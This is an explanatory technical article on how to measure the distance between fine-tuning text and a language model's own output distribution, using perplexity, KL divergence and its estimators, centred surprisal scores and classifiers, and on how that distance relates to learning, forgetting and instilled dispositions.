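# Measuring how far fine-tuning text lies from a model's own output distribution

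## What does it mean for a text to be close to a model's own output?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on prompts paired with responses its developers would like it to give. People, other language models, or the model itself may write these responses, so the text can be close to what the model would have produced anyway or something it would hardly ever produce. Researchers measure how far the text is from the model's own output with a few statistical quantities, mainly perplexity and KL divergence. They hope to use this distance to predict how well the model will learn a task, how much of its earlier ability it will lose, and whether it will acquire a lasting trait such as honesty or concern for animals.

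### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model takes some text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of about 0.34 (0.44 times 0.77).

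Continuing the same multiplication to the end of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model's output distribution is the set of these probabilities for every possible response to a prompt. Any particular answer of a hundred tokens has a tiny probability because so many other wordings are possible, so we have to compare it with the probabilities of answers the model typically gives. The distribution changes with the prompt, which includes the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before the user's words. Whether a text is close to a model's output therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

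Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves this distribution towards a fixed set of responses. The model being trained is called the student. For each example, SFT adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token of the written response more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes the update towards each token as proportional to how unlikely the student was to generate it, so a token with a probability of 0.99 has hardly any effect and one with a probability of 0.01 has a large effect. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the process runs to its end, the student's distribution comes to match that of the dataset.

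Because probabilities sum to one, making the training responses more likely makes other responses to the same prompts less likely. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training can also change its responses to other prompts. Forgetting, which much of the literature calls "catastrophic forgetting", is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour through later training. In one case from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised a model's maths score from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model did not follow the format the prompt required.

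### One prompt, four responses

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to give weight to animal suffering. One of their prompts asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider rather than move it. Four kinds of response could serve as training data for that prompt:

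- A person writes an answer, say "No. Glass, postcard, out of the window" (an invented example).
- Another model writes it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied this one for the actual dataset: "There's generally no good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of relocating it". It went on to mention the spider's possible sentience and its usefulness against insects.
- The student receives the question together with GPT-4.1's answer and puts that answer in its own words. The result is a rephrased target.
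- The student receives the question alone and answers as it ordinarily would, perhaps with a heading and a list of considerations. This is a self-output, and researchers usually keep it only if it is correct.

Closeness depends on the wording and the route to the conclusion, and two correct answers can differ a good deal in both. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) shows two solutions to an algebra problem about the reciprocals of a quadratic's roots. The human solution calls the roots a and b, while the one from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct calls them r₁ and r₂ and cites Vieta's formulas by name. The algebra is the same, but the human solution contains more tokens to which Llama assigned a low probability.

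Sorting the four responses requires knowing who wrote each one and what the prompt contained. The usual terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model's current way of responding is called its "policy". Text is on-policy when it comes from the current model under the same prompt that the training uses, and off-policy otherwise. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. Similarly, SFT on GPT-4.1's answer trains the student to continue sentences that it would not have started itself.

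Off-policy is a broad category. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to training on fixed sequences from a teacher, a model whose outputs the student learns to imitate. The term also fits training on the student's paraphrases of those sequences. De la Fuente and Conmy found that these two kinds of text affect the student's abilities differently, so they call text on-model if the student wrote it, whatever the prompt, and off-model if another model did.

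| Response | Writer | Prompt at the time of writing | On-model? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer | A person | The question | No | No |
| GPT-4.1's answer | Another model | The question and a statement of principles | No | No |
| Rephrased target | The student | The question and a reference answer | Yes | No |
| Self-output | The student | The question alone | Yes | Yes, at the start of training |
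| Answer under a special instruction, later removed | The student | The question and the instruction | Yes | No |

The last row causes the most confusion. Suppose a developer adds the instruction "consider the animal's interests", collects the student's answers, and deletes the instruction before training. The text is on-model because the student wrote it. But it is not on-policy, because the training prompt contains only the question, and given only the question the student might rarely mention the spider's interests. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an extreme version of this. They used a system prompt to make models answer like pirates, then trained the same models on those answers under a normal system prompt, where pirate talk is very improbable.

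That gap is what makes the procedure useful. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, call it context distillation: the model answers with detailed instructions in its prompt, and then trains on its own answers without them, so that it comes to behave as though the instructions were still there. Teacher and student start with identical weights, and only the difference in what each receives and has to predict drives the learning. (If a student trained on unselected samples of its own under an unchanged prompt, the first updates would cancel out on average.)

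The term "context distillation" did not originally imply that the student wrote the training text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as a way to build a fixed prompt's effect into a model's weights, using training text from a large corpus. The paper also explains why fine-tuning on the prompt would not work. A model whose prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item, whereas fine-tuning on the list makes text resembling the list more probable in general.

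Rephrasing a target is similar to removing an instruction, except that the part removed from the prompt is the reference answer. Yang and colleagues introduced the version of this method that later work adopted. Their template labels the dataset's response as a reference and asks the student to write its own response using it as a guide. For maths problems, they check whether the rewritten response keeps the same final answer, and use the original response if it does not. A dataset of "rephrased" targets can therefore contain text that the student did not write.

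Self-outputs may not match the model's output distribution exactly either. Wu and colleagues, for example, draw 32 answers from a model for each training problem and keep only those that agree with the reference solution, so the kept answers are more accurate than the model's usual output. The student also changes with the first update while the saved answers stay the same, so a fixed file of self-outputs is strictly on-policy only at the start of training.

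Who wrote a text is also a poor guide to how close it is to a model's own output. Text from a larger model of the same family is off-model but may still be quite close. De la Fuente and Conmy had Qwen3.6-27B rewrite the demonstrations for their smaller Qwen student, and those rewrites were closer than GPT-4.1's, as measured by the student's own probabilities. The pirate answers, by contrast, are on-model but far from what the student would write under the training prompt.

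### Distance before training and movement after it

Data distance is how far the training responses lie from the student's outputs. A researcher can measure it before training, as Wu and colleagues do by scoring each training response under the untrained model. Model shift is how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the student's, so measuring it requires the trained model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure model shift in *RL's Razor* by comparing the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's on the prompts of the new task.

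Much of the literature moves from the claim that a text is close to a model's own output to the claim that training on it will change the model less. Wu and colleagues find that self-outputs are highly probable under the student, and infer that a model fine-tuned on them is less likely to stray far from its initial weights. Yang and colleagues draw the same connection in a diagram, where a smaller gap between the data and the model's distribution leads to a smaller change in the parameters. This causal claim is plausible, since improbable tokens produce larger gradients, but a low distance score for the data does not establish it. Change in the weights also differs from change in the outputs, because a small change in weights can alter some outputs a great deal and a larger one can leave them much as they were.

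The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, affects model shift but not data distance. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate alone can avoid much of the damage that SFT does to general abilities. A single pass at a low learning rate over text very far from a model's own output may therefore move the model less than many passes over text close to it.

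Conversely, text selected from the student's own output can look close to that output and still cause a large shift in the behaviour the developer cares about. Suppose the student mentions the spider's possible suffering in one answer out of fifty, and a developer trains it on only those answers. Each is ordinary student prose, so most of its tokens are probable and the data look close. But if the training succeeds, the student will go from mentioning the suffering in 2% of its answers to mentioning it in nearly all of them.

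### What it means for a disposition to hold

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A claim that training has instilled a disposition can mean that the behaviour is strong where one would expect it. De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 5 for how much concern for animal welfare it expressed.

It can also mean that the behaviour generalises to situations unlike the training examples. In their plainest test of this, they trained a model to put the final answers to maths problems in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to questions about gifts or technical help. After training on examples alone, it mostly did not, so a model can learn a behaviour thoroughly in one domain and show little of it elsewhere.

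It can also mean that the behaviour lasts. Models often go through further training after they acquire a disposition, usually with some other aim. Wash-out happens when later training erodes an instilled disposition that it does not target. To test for it, researchers instil the behaviour, continue training on harmless, unrelated data, and measure the behaviour again.

A single score can fail to distinguish the first two senses. The welfare test used 200 prompts: thirty each from home advice, practical advice, roleplay, creative writing, coding and factual questions, plus twenty adversarial ones, such as claims that shrimp feel no pain. The training examples were ordinary advice questions with an animal angle. A higher average could come from firmer concern for animals in advice or from concern that had spread to roleplay and stories. On the coding and factual prompts, a good response doesn't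 bring up animals where they aren't relevant.

Distance from the model's own output matters in practice because developers often teach dispositions through authored demonstrations, which are responses that someone has written or commissioned to display the behaviour. This method appeals to developers because they can decide which reasons to include, how firmly to state them and where to end the answer, and can read everything before training begins. De la Fuente and Conmy, for example, started from a short "constitution", which states that moral consideration should follow the capacity to suffer and that fish, shrimp and insects may have this capacity. GPT-4.1 wrote answers from these principles and then revised them so that the reasons fitted each question.

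Sampling from the student gives a developer much less control over the demonstrations. If the student's answers seldom mention the spider's interests, the developer will have few demonstrations to collect. But GPT-4.1's text comes with its own vocabulary, sentence habits and way of reasoning, and ordinary SFT makes all of these more probable, even if the developer wants to teach only the concern for spiders. Having the student rewrite the demonstrations would bring them closer to its own output, but could weaken the reasons the author included.

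## How are perplexity, likelihood and KL divergence computed, and what does each leave out?

Most measures of data distance start from the probability that the student assigns to each token of a response. Suppose an answer to the question about the spider begins "Move the spider tenderly". If each word is one token, the student might assign them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05. Their product, 0.0324, is the likelihood of the sequence. Longer responses have inconveniently small likelihoods, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood here is −3.43.

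The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability:

surprisal = −log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The four surprisals are 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 3.00 nats, so a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing and an improbable one adds a lot. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, treat surprisal as a measure of how much information a token carries for a particular student. (They also record the token's rank among the student's candidates, since an improbable token may still be the second choice.)

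Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a response of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(total surprisal / T)

Here the average is 3.43 / 4 = 0.857 nats, and the perplexity is about 2.36. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) equivalently defines perplexity as the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) interprets a perplexity of 6 as the uncertainty of rolling a fair six-sided die.

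The word "tenderly" accounts for 87% of the example's total surprisal, and without it the perplexity falls from 2.36 to about 1.16. The perplexity alone doesn't show this, because four tokens with probabilities of about 0.42 each would also give 2.36. In a longer response, one unlikely word barely changes the perplexity. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if all hundred have a probability of 0.9.

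Differences between writers are often concentrated in a few tokens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, compared the responses in several datasets with models' own answers to the same problems. Most tokens were similar in the two sets, because grammar largely dictates them, and a small number of outliers accounted for the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to style, which shows in conjunctions and transitional words. Finding where a text departs from the student's usual output therefore requires looking at the surprisal of each token.

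In practice, averages fall in a narrow range. Yang, Lai and colleagues report the average surprisal of maths solutions from six teacher models under one student model, Qwen-2.5-7B. It ranged from 0.55 nats for Magistral-Small to 1.36 nats for GPT-OSS-20B, or perplexities of 1.7 and 3.9.

A dataset's perplexity also depends on how it is averaged. Two equally long responses with perplexities of 2 and 8 have a mean perplexity of 5, but averaging the negative log-likelihood over all their tokens and then exponentiating gives 4. Pooling tokens this way also gives long responses more weight than short ones. Published perplexities are comparable only if they use the same averaging method.

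### Why perplexity is not a distance

When a student has several ways to answer a question, it gives each a probability below 1, so even its own answers have a perplexity above 1. This is a problem for using perplexity as a distance, because the distance between a student and itself should be zero. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) deals with the same problem in measuring how far fine-tuning had moved a model. Its score is the fine-tuned model's average surprisal at the original model's predictions. The score is above zero even before any training, because the original model doesn't give its own predictions a probability of 1, and the paper's equations need an added constant to allow for this.

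We can find the size of this floor by splitting the average surprisal into two parts. Call whoever or whatever wrote the responses the source, and let source(y) be the probability that it writes response y. For any response,

−log student(y) = −log source(y) + log [source(y) / student(y)]

Averaging both sides over responses from the source gives

cross-entropy = entropy of the source + KL(source‖student)

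The cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the source's text under the student. The entropy is the average surprisal of that text under the source itself, so it is high when the source's answers vary and zero when they are always the same. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. All three here are measured over whole responses, whereas perplexity uses a per-token average.

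*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, uses the same split to explain what SFT does. The SFT loss is the cross-entropy, and the source's entropy stays constant during training, so reducing the loss reduces KL(source‖student) by the same amount. We can therefore ignore the entropy within a single training run, but not when comparing two datasets, because each has its own entropy.

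Suppose a student model answers a question with A half the time and B half the time, and each answer is a single token. Every answer in a dataset then has a probability of 0.5 under the student, so the dataset has a perplexity of 2 whatever its mix of A and B.

| How the source answers | Student's average surprisal | Source's entropy | KL(source‖student) | KL(student‖source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
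| A 50%, B 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Always A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Infinite |

Perplexity can't tell these datasets apart, although training on the last would eliminate B.

Much the same happens when a developer keeps only the one in fifty of the student's answers that mention the spider's possible suffering. The perplexity may hardly change, but each kept answer is fifty times as probable under the selected source as under the student, so KL(source‖student) is log 50, or 3.9 nats per response. For a response of a hundred tokens, that is 0.04 nats per token, much less than the differences between teachers that Yang, Lai and colleagues found.

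Most fine-tuning datasets have only one response per prompt, so the source's entropy is unclear. Taken literally, the dataset describes a source that always gives that response and has no entropy. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) takes a fixed test text literally in this way when it splits average surprisal into entropy and KL divergence, using simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The entropy term matters only for very short contexts, because longer ones seldom occur twice in the text. The KL divergence from the literal dataset then nearly equals the average surprisal and adds no information. It is more useful to measure the KL divergence between the student and the writer, who could have answered differently, but a single response doesn't show how much the writer's answers would vary.

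### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, as the middle row of the table shows. KL(source‖student) is the average of log [source(y) / student(y)] over the source's responses, and is large when the source often writes things that the student rarely would. KL(student‖source) is the average of log [student(y) / source(y)] over the student's responses, and is large when the student often writes things that the source rarely would. In that row, the student answers B half the time and the source answers B 1% of the time. KL(source‖student) therefore gives B little weight, while KL(student‖source) gives it a weight of one half and grows without limit as the source's probability of answering B approaches zero.

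The direction of the KL divergence also affects what training produces. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh give the example of fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one with two peaks. If the samples come from the complicated distribution, the centre of the fit can lie between the peaks, where few plausible values are, whereas sampling from the simple one gives a more concentrated fit. SFT samples from the source, so it pushes the student to cover everything in the dataset.

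KL(source‖student) is the natural choice for measuring a dataset's distance from a student, since the developer already has samples from the source, but it also requires the probability that the source would have written each response. A developer can compute that probability if the source is another model with public weights, but not if people wrote the text. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (2021), a study of the information in the sounds of words, notes more generally that we observe samples of language and not the distribution behind them. Sampling from the student instead doesn't help, because KL(student‖source) requires the probability that a person would have written each of the student's answers.

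Proprietary models can present the same difficulty. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) notes that their developers may not reveal token probabilities, which rules out computing a divergence directly. Even if GPT-4.1's probabilities were available, the source of the animal-welfare dataset would be the whole procedure that produced it, including the statement of principles in the prompt and the later revision, rather than GPT-4.1 alone.

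A researcher can still bound KL(source‖student) for human text. Entropy can't be negative, so the student's average surprisal is an upper bound. For a lower bound, the researcher can train a second model on writing from the same people and subtract its average surprisal on their held-out text from the student's. This works because, as *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* explains, a model's cross-entropy is never below the entropy of the source. If the second model averages 0.9 nats per token and the student averages 1.2, the divergence is between 0.3 and 1.2 nats per token, apart from sampling error. A better second model brings the lower bound closer to the true value.

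Model shift is easier to measure because the trained model and the original student are both available, so we can estimate KL divergence in either direction. Whether the result predicts forgetting is a separate question.

### How to estimate KL divergence, and how noisy the estimates are

An exact calculation is impossible even for two open models. As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain, the sum runs over every possible string, and there are infinitely many. Researchers therefore sample. The basic method, for KL(a‖b), has only a few steps:

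1. Generate responses from a.
2. Compute the log-probability of each response under a and under b.
3. Subtract the second from the first, and average the differences.

The average approaches the true KL divergence as the number of samples grows, but it can be inaccurate when there are few. In the table's middle row, a sample of A contributes log(0.99/0.5), or 0.68, and a sample of B contributes log(0.01/0.5), or −3.91. Ten samples will usually contain no B and average 0.68, slightly above the true 0.64. Five samples that include one B average −0.24, although a KL divergence can't be negative.

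In 2020, John Schulman proposed an alternative that is never negative, and many training libraries use it under the name k3. For each sample it computes r − 1 − log r, where r is the probability under b divided by the probability under a. In the same example, this gives 0.19 for every A and 45 for every B. The long-run average is still 0.64, but it now depends heavily on the rare value of 45.

A third method samples a response and, at each position, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It then adds up these divergences to get an estimate for the response. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, never negative and never noisier than the basic method's. The method needs little extra computation, because a model already computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary when it generates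 a token.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. The fine-tuned model then generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 review openings, and they used these samples to estimate its KL divergence from the model before fine-tuning.

| Estimator | One sample per opening | Ten samples per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
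| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after the plus-or-minus signs are standard deviations, and they are small partly because the estimates combine hundreds of openings. If the errors for different openings are independent, a standard deviation of 0.16 for the average implies about 3.6 for one sample from one opening, which is more than half the estimated value. KL estimates are therefore much better suited to comparing whole datasets or models than to sorting individual examples.

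k3 became unreliable when the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review. The original model gave these reviews a far higher probability, so r became huge. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical problems in computing this ratio. This matters when measuring a disposition, because successful training makes some of the student's old behaviour very rare, which is when k3 is least reliable.

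The k3 estimate of KL divergence also requires text sampled from the right model. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* says the estimate is valid only for tokens drawn from the distribution named on the left, a in the notation above. On other tokens, k3 is still non-negative and reflects some difference between the models, but it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. This problem arises when a researcher runs the original and trained models over a file of human answers and averages k3. The exact divergence at each position of the human text is easier to interpret, because it measures how far the models' next-token predictions differ in contexts that people write. Those may not be the contexts that either model reaches by itself.

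### Length, tokenisers and prompts

Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response, so ranking responses by total log-likelihood favours short ones. Averaging the log-likelihood per token removes this bias but introduces a subtler one. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the first tokens of reasoning steps.

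They collected twenty solutions to each of 800 maths problems from four models and scored all 16,000 under Qwen3-4B-Base. For each problem, they then picked the five solutions that scored as most natural under that model. With each of four scores, including perplexity, the selected solutions tended to have longer steps. The reasoning can branch at the start of a step, so the first token tends to be improbable whatever follows. In one example, "But again, only some cases are covered" has eight tokens and an average log-probability of −2.15. A 67-token step that also opens with "But again" averages −0.41 because so many predictable tokens follow the opening.

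Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. One excludes the first token of every step, which also discards any information it carries about how well the text fits the student. The other uses a regression to estimate how much the proportion of first tokens affects the average, and subtracts only that effect. Total response length had a much weaker effect in their data than step length.

A model ends its response by generating a special stop token, whose probability is part of the response's probability. GPT-4.1 might stop after two sentences where the student would nearly always go on to a list. The difference then shows up only in the probability of the stop token, which some scoring scripts leave out.

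Differences between tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, complicate comparisons of perplexity between students. Suppose two students each give a sentence a total surprisal of 12 nats, but one tokeniser divides it into four tokens and the other into six. The perplexities are 20 and 7.4, although the sentence is equally probable under both students. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* restricts fair comparison to models with the same vocabulary. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters gives a fairer figure. The problem doesn't arise when a researcher ranks several datasets under one student.

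A text's perplexity can depend heavily on whether the model is given the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, then scored the answer with Falcon, an open model, without including the request. The perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text. Capybaras are seldom mentioned alongside black holes, so the answer looks improbable unless the model is also given the request.

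Anyone preparing training data has the prompts, but may score the answers with the wrong version of them. A chat model reads a conversation in a fixed template that marks the start of each turn and usually includes a system prompt. The scoring prompt has to match the training prompt in all these respects. The pirate answers from the previous section would look close to the model's distribution under the pirate instruction but far from it under the normal one. Rephrased targets carry the same risk, because the student wrote them with a reference answer in view. Zhang and colleagues tested such rewrites and found that their statistics under the plain question still differed from those of the model's own answers, even though a human reader might think the two similar in style.

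The result can also depend on how much of the response the student is given as context. In *The Signal Is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) scored reasoning from three teachers, and the teachers ranked differently with only a few preceding steps as context than with the full context.

The student model used to score the text should be the one that will be fine-tuned. Developers usually release a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further as an assistant. Yang, Lai and colleagues worked with base models, and Just and colleagues with instruction-tuned ones. The two versions can differ a good deal in how they open and format an answer, so a text's perplexity under one is a poor substitute for its perplexity under the other.

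### Text that scores too well

Memorisation is one reason a text can have low surprisal without resembling the student's usual answers. Hans and colleagues tested their perplexity-based detector of machine text on eleven famous texts, and it classified three as machine-written. The US Constitution had the most machine-like score. They point out that this result is less strange than it seems, because a language model is likely to produce a text it has memorised.

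A text the student model has memorised can have a low average negative log-probability per token even if the student would almost never produce it. If a dataset answered a question about a spider with a famous poem, the student might give the first few words a very low probability and nearly all the rest a probability close to 1, so the average would be low. Published solutions to well-known maths problems could look close to the student's own output for the same reason.

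Text sampled at a low temperature also scores too well. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the token probabilities before sampling. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values make probable tokens even more probable. Wang and colleagues, for instance, generated their solutions at 0.6. Low-temperature text contains fewer unlikely tokens than text the student samples at temperature 1, so its average surprisal is lower.

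A biased coin shows why this makes the text unusual. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it a hundred times. The most probable sequence is a hundred heads, but it occurs less than once in 30,000 attempts. Nearly every sequence contains some tails, about ten on average. The coin's entropy is 0.33 nats per toss, and a typical sequence has an average surprisal close to that, while the average for a hundred heads is only 0.11.

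The general result is the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem. For a source whose statistics are stable over time, the average surprisal of one sufficiently long sample, measured under the source itself, approaches the source's entropy per token. *Contrastive Entropy* (2016) uses the theorem to justify estimating a cross-entropy from a single long text. For data distance, it means that a typical sample from the student is one whose average surprisal is near the student's entropy. A sample well below that is unusually likely, and a sample well above it is unusually unlikely. (Language satisfies the theorem's assumptions only roughly, and a response of forty tokens may not be long enough.)

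Lowering the temperature of the coin to 0.5 raises the chance of heads from 90% to 98.8%. The original coin's average surprisal is 0.13 nats on these new tosses and 0.33 nats on its own, so by perplexity the new tosses look closer to the original coin than its own tosses are. KL divergence gives the opposite ranking, because KL(low-temperature‖original) is 0.07 nats per toss and the original coin's divergence from itself is zero. A developer who selects data for the lowest perplexity may therefore end up with text that is blander and less varied than the student's normal output.

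### Comparing observed with expected surprisal

One remedy is to compare each token's surprisal with the expected surprisal of a token sampled from the student at the same position. This expected value is the student's entropy at that position, which a program can compute exactly from the next-token probabilities. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds* calls the exponential of this entropy the local perplexity and describes it as a generalised count of the ways the text could branch.

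Zhang and colleagues subtract one from the other:

centred score = log p(token) + entropy of the student's next-token distribution

A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. If the student gives twenty words equal probability, its entropy is also 3.0 nats and the score, entropy minus surprisal, is zero. If it instead gives one other word a probability of 0.95, its entropy is 0.2 nats and the score is −2.8. Surprisal is the same in both cases, although the writer departs from what the student would do only in the second.

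The scores average zero on text the student samples at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues cap extreme scores, then add the scores up over a response. They prove that, on the student's own text, the probability of a total below a negative threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold is lowered. They also prove that, among scores that add a function of the distribution to the log-probability, this one best separates the student's tokens from others under their signal-to-noise criterion.

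Another of their claims needs a correction. According to *Towards On-Policy SFT*, the average score on text from another source equals −KL(source‖student) per token. By the split derived earlier, the average is actually

entropy of the student − entropy of the source − KL(source‖student)

The average centred score equals −KL(source‖student) only if the source and student have the same entropy. For the source that always answers A, the average is 0.69 − 0 − 0.69 = 0, the same as for a perfect copy of the student, so the centred score, like perplexity, fails to detect the difference. For the low-temperature coin, the average is +0.19. A positive average therefore indicates that the text is less varied than the student's, and researchers should aim for zero rather than the highest possible score.

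Another option is to divide observed surprisal by expected surprisal, as Hans and colleagues do in Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text. The numerator is the average surprisal of the text under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator, called log cross-perplexity, is the average surprisal that Falcon-7B-Instruct would give to next tokens drawn from a closely related model, Falcon-7B, at the same positions. The two models must share a tokeniser. Human text has a ratio of about 1, and the detector classifies text below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73 because its strange subject raised both the numerator and the denominator. On three collections of news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's text and misclassified about one human text in 10,000.

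Small choices in the code affect such scores. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written disaster posts, reports that the code it ran averages the denominator over every position except padding, which includes special tokens and positions that the numerator leaves out.

Binoculars detects machine-written text, which is different from measuring how far training data lies from a student model's own output distribution. When Hans and colleagues told Llama 2 to write like a pirate, the detector missed only about 1% more of its text. The text was still recognisably machine-written, even though it would be improbable under an ordinary prompt. To measure data distance, a researcher would divide the student's log-perplexity on the text by the student's entropy under the training prompt. That ratio is still 1 for the source that always answers A. It is also unstable when the student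 is almost certain of every token, because the entropy is then close to zero.

### Training a classifier to tell the sources apart

A classifier can detect missing variety that these scores overlook. The researcher generates the student's answers to the training prompts, mixes them with an equal number of responses from the dataset, and trains a model to predict where each one came from. If its probabilities are accurate, the log-odds that a response came from the dataset equal log [source(y) / student(y)]. Averaging this value over dataset responses gives KL(source‖student) without using either model's token probabilities.

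In the example with two answers, every B in the mixture comes from the student, and an A is twice as likely to come from the source that always answers A as from the student. The log-odds for an A are therefore log 2, or 0.69, which is the correct divergence. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* trains a classifier of this general kind for models that reason about images, because the classifier needs only samples from the source. The paper uses the classifier's scores as a reward that moves the model towards the supervision text, so it doesn't test the scores as a measure of distance.

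A classifier's weakness is that it can rely on any consistent difference between the two sets of responses. If GPT-4.1's answers never have headings and the student's always do, the classifier can separate them perfectly and the estimated divergence becomes very large, even if the reasoning is the same. A flexible classifier may also memorise a small training set, so the divergence has to be estimated on held-out responses. A dataset with one response per prompt can reveal only patterns that recur across prompts.

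None of these measures accounts for what a token means. Suppose the student would begin its answer about the spider with "No" 95% of the time and "Yes" 5% of the time, and the rest of the answer would be equally predictable either way. In a 100-token response, switching from "No" to "Yes" reverses the advice but raises the perplexity by about 3%. A few punctuation changes could raise it more. Some researchers instead measure distance along a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a particular trait, which at least concerns the behaviour the developer wants to change.

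## Do models learn a task better from responses they already find likely?

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers often gives better results on reasoning tasks than fine-tuning it on people's answers. One explanation is that models write out more of the steps. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) argued in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* that familiarity also contributes, because the model-written answers had lower perplexity under the student model before training. To separate familiarity from detail, they had GPT-4 correct the student's own attempts with as few changes as possible. The corrected attempts stayed close to the student's wording and gained little detail, but still made good training data.

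Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) turned the observation into a rule for choosing data. Their method, GRAPE, which they describe in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data Are Those That Fit*, collects responses to each prompt from several models and trains the student on the one with the highest average log-probability under the student. That is also the response with the lowest perplexity. On a collection of reasoning problems, GRAPE beat training on the strongest model's responses by up to 13.8 percentage points, averaged over benchmarks. (Wu and colleagues apply a similar preference to single tokens, mainly to limit forgetting.)

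Harada and colleagues (2025) examined the relation across whole datasets in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality*. They trained more than 1,000 models, combining a range of base models with datasets for code, maths and general instructions. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity often predicted the gain better than superficial similarity between the training data and the benchmark did.

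GRAPE compares responses to the same prompt, so differences between the questions can't explain its results. Harada and colleagues compare datasets that also differ in topic, format and quality. Their result makes perplexity a useful predictor, but it doesn't show that rewriting a dataset to lower its perplexity would help.

### Why a student learns nothing from its own average output

If familiarity were all that mattered, the ideal training set would be the student's own answers, with nothing removed. A short calculation shows that such a set teaches nothing on average. Let p(y) be the probability that the student gives to response y under the training prompt, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. SFT on y moves the weights along ∇ log p(y), which equals ∇p(y) / p(y). Averaged over the student's own samples, the update is

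Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

= ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the updates cancel.

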